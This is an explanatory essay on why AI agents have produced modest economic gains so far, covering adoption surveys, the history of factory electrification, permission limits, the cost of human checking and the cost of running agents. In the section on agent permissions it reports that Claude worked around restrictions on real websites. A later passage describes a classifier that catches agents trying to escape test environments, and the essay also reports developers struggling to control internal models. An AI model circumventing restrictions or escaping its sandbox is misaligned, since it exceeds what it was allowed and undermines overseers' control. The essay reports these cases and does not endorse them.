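Gains of this size are hard to find outside the AI industry. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), only 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit. Output per hour in US nonfarm businesses grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (November 2026). That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years.

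AI can create gains that don't show up in a firm's profits, because competition passes them on to customers. Suppose an accounting firm charges $1,100 for a monthly report that costs it $1,000 to produce, and AI cuts the cost to $420. The firm's profit per report rises from $100 to $680. But if its rivals use the same AI, they will undercut one another until the price is perhaps $520. The firm again earns $100 per report and could truthfully tell McKinsey that AI has had no effect on its profit, even though its clients save $580 per report.

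National statistics can miss gains from AI because they average over the whole economy. If AI helps with 10% of all working hours and saves a fifth of that time, it saves 2% of all hours. If those savings built up over four years, they would add about half a percentage point to productivity growth each year, which is hard to distinguish from normal fluctuations.

The AI industry is also still small by this standard. OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about $73 billion a year at their latest reported rates, or roughly 0.2% of US GDP, and some of that comes from other countries. Even if customers got five dollars of benefit for each dollar they spent, the total benefit would be a little over 1% of US GDP.

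Economic statistics leave out some benefits, such as a report that arrives a week early or an afternoon of work that an accountant saves and takes as free time at the office.

The statistics can also make AI look more valuable than it is. US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, and Axios (November 2026) reported that investment in the AI build-out was one reason for the government's upward revision. Building a data center adds to GDP whether or not anyone gets much use out of the models that run there. Fast growth during a construction boom is therefore poor evidence that AI has made workers more productive.

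Nobody can observe the same economy without AI, so productivity growth of 2.1% could include a large contribution from AI or none. AI added about 0.6 points if productivity would otherwise have grown by 1.5%, and nothing if it would have grown by 2.1% anyway. A contribution of several points a year is much harder to reconcile with the figures, because it would mean that productivity would have fallen without AI.

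## What else holds back the value of AI?

Companies outside the AI industry have reported small gains from AI so far, and limited autonomy is only one possible reason. Firms may be slow to change how they work, forbid agents from doing some things they are able to do, or have too few people to check the output. Agents may also cost too much to run. One way to compare these explanations is to ask what would happen if agents could finish far more work alone tomorrow and nothing else changed.

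### How quickly are companies adopting AI?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because people and organizations take time to adapt. They distinguish inventing better models, building products with them and getting people to use the products, and think each stage has its own speed limit. For example, a hospital might buy an AI product in a day but take years to change its staffing and its rules about who signs what.

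Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, warns against confusing access to AI with use of it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users used them on a given day. Use then rose sharply when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, so one product update removed much of that barrier. Other barriers last longer. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-20th-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious to everyone.

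Even widespread use may create little value. If the lawyers on both sides of a case use AI to write longer filings, neither side gains an advantage and the judge has more to read.

The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI. From November 2025 to January 2026, 18% said they did (Bonney, Breaux et al., *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 2026). Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* gives the figure for May, and *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the latest one. TechInformed collects other surveys that found much higher rates of AI use.

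| What the survey counts | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US firms that use AI in any business function | Winter 2025–26 | 18% |
| The same, weighted by number of employees | Winter 2025–26 | 32% |
| US firms that use AI in any business function | May 2026 | 19.8% |
| US workplaces that use AI in any business function | December 2026 | 25.0% |
| Workers who use generative AI for work | November 2025 | 41% |
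| Labor force at firms that have adopted AI | About the end of 2025 | 78% |

The Census Bureau's basic measure counts a shop with three employees as much as a bank with 100,000, but weighting firms by size only raises the share using AI from 18% to 32%. According to TechInformed, the Federal Reserve also attributes the spread between surveys to differences in how they word their questions and how much use they require before counting it. Some respondents also know more than others about AI use at their firm, and some may give the answer they think sounds better. None of these figures measures how much work AI does. Among the firms that used AI last winter, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions.

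AI adoption seems to be speeding up. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), the share of firms using AI rose by about seven percentage points in roughly a year, compared with 3.9 points in the year to mid-2025, though the earlier surveys used a narrower question. The latest figure is also 2.3 points higher than firms had predicted six months earlier. Adoption of agents is lower. Tian's *A Data-Driven Explanation* cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which put agent deployment in single digits in almost every business function.

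Some evidence suggests that reorganization matters more than access to AI. Bonney and colleagues found that firms were more likely to have cut jobs if they used AI in many functions and invested in changing their operations. After accounting for these two factors, they found no significant link between job cuts and how much individual workers used AI in their tasks. These findings are only correlations, and job cuts are not a direct measure of the value AI creates.

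Layoffs attributed to AI have not risen steadily as models have improved. US employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 planned job cuts in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October, according to Lichtenberg. Agents became more capable over those months, so ability alone can't explain the drop. But employers' stated reasons are a poor guide to why they cut jobs, and the count leaves out jobs that companies stop filling.

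### Electric motors in factories built for steam

In 1900, about 20 years after the invention of the light bulb, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories, according to Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) puts the share at just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. Manufacturing output per unit of labor and capital grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades before 1919, then by more than 5% a year over the next ten years.

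The delay had much to do with how factories were built. In an older factory, one central source of power turned long overhead shafts, which drove the machines through belts. At first, owners often added electric motors that turned sections of the same shafts. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then place machines in the order of the work, put up lighter, single-story buildings, and change one department without stopping the whole plant. But this usually required a new factory, and it made little sense to scrap an old one that still worked.

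The boom had causes besides reorganization. Electricity became much cheaper after about 1914, and industrial wages rose by 50% to 70% relative to other prices as mass immigration from Europe ended. Owners therefore had new reasons to save labor while they were learning to use the motors.

The electric share of factory power is more comparable to the share of working time that involves AI than to the Census Bureau's measure, which counts a firm even if it uses AI for only one small job. The Census Bureau's measure has risen faster than the electric share did, which grew by only two or three percentage points a year. In slides based on the 2025 essay, Narayanan estimated that 0.5% to 3.5% of US work hours involved AI, although 40% of adults were using generative AI. By that measure, AI was about where factory electricity had been in 1900. The estimate is now old, and the share has probably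 risen a good deal.

If slow adoption is the main limit, making agents more autonomous would add little value in the first few years. Firms that already use AI widely would benefit, but the others would have to reorganize first.

However, companies might need to reorganize less for a sufficiently autonomous agent than factories did for electric motors. An electric motor that replaced a steam engine in an old factory mostly saved fuel. An agent that could take over an accountant's work, using the same software and files, would save the accountant's wages even if the company changed nothing else. The comparison with electricity fits today's agents better, because companies have to prepare files and instructions for them.

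### What are agents allowed to do?

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

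Claude was as capable after the suspension as before it. The suspension covered tests, not customers' use, so it probably had little immediate effect on value. But it shows that a few incidents can lead a company to withdraw permission from every agent in a category of work. It also suggests that ability and permission can conflict, because an agent that keeps looking for another way to finish a task may be both more useful and more likely to get around a rule.

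Developers may also withhold a model entirely. In November 2026 Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer thought their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. Axios also reported that both companies have models far more powerful than the ones they sell and have struggled to control them in internal tests. Outside customers get no value from a withheld model, though it may still speed up the developer's own research. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, so the companies may restrict internal use as well.

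Most companies that use AI have more ordinary concerns. Forrester's *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* argues that companies must be able to log each autonomous action and defend it to an auditor, and that this currently costs too much. Forrester has an interest in emphasizing such problems because it sells advice on them, but liability also limits the use of AI in medicine. In a survey discussed in the guide to AI as normal technology, most US doctors said they used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. Malpractice law and professional codes discourage doctors from leaving the decision to AI.

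A rare but expensive mistake can justify withholding permission from a very reliable agent. Suppose an accountant's check on an agent's work costs $100 and would prevent a $2 million mistake, such as sending every customer's records to a stranger. Skipping the check saves money only if the agent makes that mistake less than once in 20,000 tasks. To be 95% confident of this from testing alone, the company would need about 60,000 test runs without such a mistake. At $20 each, these runs would cost $1.2 million.

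An AI may therefore be able to do a task long before a company permits it to. Frequent model releases could lengthen this delay, because a new model may behave differently and the company can't fully rely on the previous model's record.

If permission is the main limit, agents with more autonomy would add almost no value until the rules changed. Their value to customers could even fall if developers decided the new agents were too dangerous to release.

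### Can people check all the work?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the main limit on growth will be people's capacity to verify what agents do. In their model, the cost of automating work falls quickly, while the cost of checking it falls much more slowly. In an account of the research, the business school MIT Sloan describes the cost of human verification as a "stubborn plateau". Companies then have to leave work undone or use results nobody has checked. Catalini and colleagues warn that widespread use of unchecked work could lead to a "Hollow Economy", in which agents produce a great deal that only seems useful.

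In the eight-hour accounting task from the economic models, an accountant needs two hours to check an agent's result and eight hours to redo the task if the agent failed. The table shows how this limits the number of tasks one accountant can finish in a 40-hour week.

| Agent's success rate | Share of results checked | Tasks per week |
|---|---|---|
| No agent | – | 5 |
| 60% | All | 8 |
| 90% | All | 14 |
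| 99% | All | 19 |
| 99% | One in five | 96 |

As long as the accountant checks everything, even a perfect agent can't raise the total above 20. Running more agents doesn't help either, because their results wait in a queue to be checked. Checking only one result in five removes most of the limit, and if the agent succeeds 99% of the time, fewer than one wrong result a week gets through. If it succeeded only 60% of the time, about a third of all tasks would get through with mistakes.

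There is little direct evidence of review backlogs. A software practitioner's post, *2025 make coding agents work, 2026 make them work better*, describes agents writing code faster than people can review it, but gives no data. At Anthropic, engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If they reviewed it all, they must have reviewed each change faster or had help from AI. Review evidently did not set a fixed limit on how much code they could merge, though review quality may have fallen.

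Automation can also reduce the human work that checking requires. A computer can verify a formal proof, and Anthropic's automated check caught far more planted dangerous commands than human testers did. But for the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, an automated judge accepted two to three times as much work as people did. Catalini and colleagues' argument is therefore more convincing for work like jewelry design than for code or mathematics.

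If checking is the main limit, more autonomous agents would help only until the people who check their work ran out of time. After that, they would add more value only if people agreed to check less. Agents that took on longer projects without becoming more reliable could make the problem worse, because people would have more to read for each project.

### Does a long run cost more than a person?

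In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord used a chart from METR to compare the hourly costs of AI agents and software engineers. He divided the cost of running an agent on a task by the time the task would take a person. For example, an agent that costs $26 to run on a task that would take a person two hours has an hourly cost of $13, however long the agent runs.

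| Agent and task | Cost per hour of human work |
|---|---|
| Grok 4, at its cheapest | $0.40 |
| Grok 4, near the limit of its ability | $13 |
| GPT-5, 45-minute tasks | $13 |
| GPT-5, two-hour tasks | $120 |
| o3, at its cheapest | $40 |
| o3, 1.5-hour tasks | $350 |
| Human software engineer | $120 |

A model can cost ten or more times as much per hour on tasks near the limit of its ability as on easier ones, and it fails about half the time on those harder tasks. Ord found moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising with each generation of models. If so, METR's horizons would show what agents can do regardless of cost, and affordable agents would fall further behind those horizons over time.

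These cost estimates are probably too high. Ord warned that the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates based on an older, more expensive model. The method also uses the budget an agent needs to reach a given horizon, but part of that budget pays for successes on much longer tasks, so a typical success at the horizon should cost less. All of these models also date from 2025 or earlier. At the same budget per attempt, Claude Fable 5.2's higher success rate on the Remote Labor Index would more than halve the cost per successful project compared with Fable 5.

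Stakenborg (2026), in *Agent Economics*, argues that reliability matters more than price. Suppose an agent costs *c* per hour of human work, a person earns *w* per hour, and the agent's chance of success falls by half with every *h* hours of task length, as in Ord's half-life model. If the agent retries until it succeeds, it is cheaper than the person for tasks of length *t* when

*t* < *h* × log₂(*w* / *c*)

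With *c* at $13 and *w* at $120, this limit is 3.2 half-lives. Making the agent ten times cheaper raises the limit to 6.5 half-lives, which has about the same effect as doubling the half-life at the old price.

The result depends heavily on the half-life model, which underestimates agents' success on long tasks. If success followed METR's type of curve, with the same steepness as in the 12-hour example, the agent would be cheaper for tasks up to about 24 times its horizon instead of 3.2 times. Both calculations leave out the cost of checking each attempt and assume that a failed task might succeed on the next try. Stakenborg published a revised version of the model after Ord commented on it.

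If cost is the main limit, giving agents more autonomy would create more value as long as each attempt cost the same. An agent that succeeded twice as often would cost half as much per success. But if the extra autonomy came from longer and more expensive runs, much of the value wouldn't be realized until prices fell. For the $400 accounting task, a $20 run is already cheap, and making it free would save less than skipping one check. Price matters more for work that people do cheaply, and for very long runs with a low chance of success.

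### How the explanations overlap

The success of coding agents fits all of these explanations. Programmers adopt new software readily, can undo an agent's changes, can check code with automatic tests and earn enough to justify expensive runs. Agents are also unusually good at coding. The rapid spread of coding agents therefore doesn't show which limit matters most in other fields.

The effects of these limits also multiply. Suppose a quarter of companies use agents for work like the $400 task, and their rules allow agents to do half of it. As before, an unnoticed mistake costs $4,000. The table shows the average saving per task across all companies, including those that don't use agents.

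| | Agent succeeds 90% of the time | Agent always succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Current adoption and permission, all work checked | $30 | $35 |
| Current adoption and permission, no checks | −$2.50 | $47.50 |
| Half of companies, three-quarters of tasks, all work checked | $90 | $105 |
| Half of companies, three-quarters of tasks, no checks | −$7.50 | $142.50 |

In this invented example, a perfect agent would add only $5 per task if nothing else changed. Wider adoption and permission would add $60 even if the agent didn't improve. But the 90% agent could save at most $90, because dropping the checks would lose money.

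Better agents would probably change the other limits too. Hong and colleagues expect people to hand over more tasks as agents improve, as Epoch AI has partly done with basic charts. They suggest that AI's economic impact has lagged because people still have to find and fix each mistake. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, the technology scholar Lee Vinsel (2026) argues that slow adoption is normal because most people adopt a tool only when its usefulness is obvious and well understood. Better agents could therefore still speed up adoption.

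Narayanan and Kapoor also see a problem with the agents themselves. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), they helped write a paper proposing that developers measure agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged. They still expect barriers outside the technology to remain after agents improve. Auditors' signatures and malpractice laws are clear examples. The disagreement is mainly about how much of the delay comes from such rules and how much from sensible caution about agents that still make mistakes.

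Giving agents permission to act and checking their work can also take up the same people's time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for agents trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When it flags an agent, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This lets agents run without constant supervision, but someone has to investigate each alert, and a false alarm ends a run that might have succeeded.

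Slow adoption can in turn hold back autonomy. Narayanan argues that AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing, which requires people to use it. Self-driving cars took decades partly because companies needed experience on real roads to make the cars safer, but could get it only as fast as the cars became safe enough to drive there.
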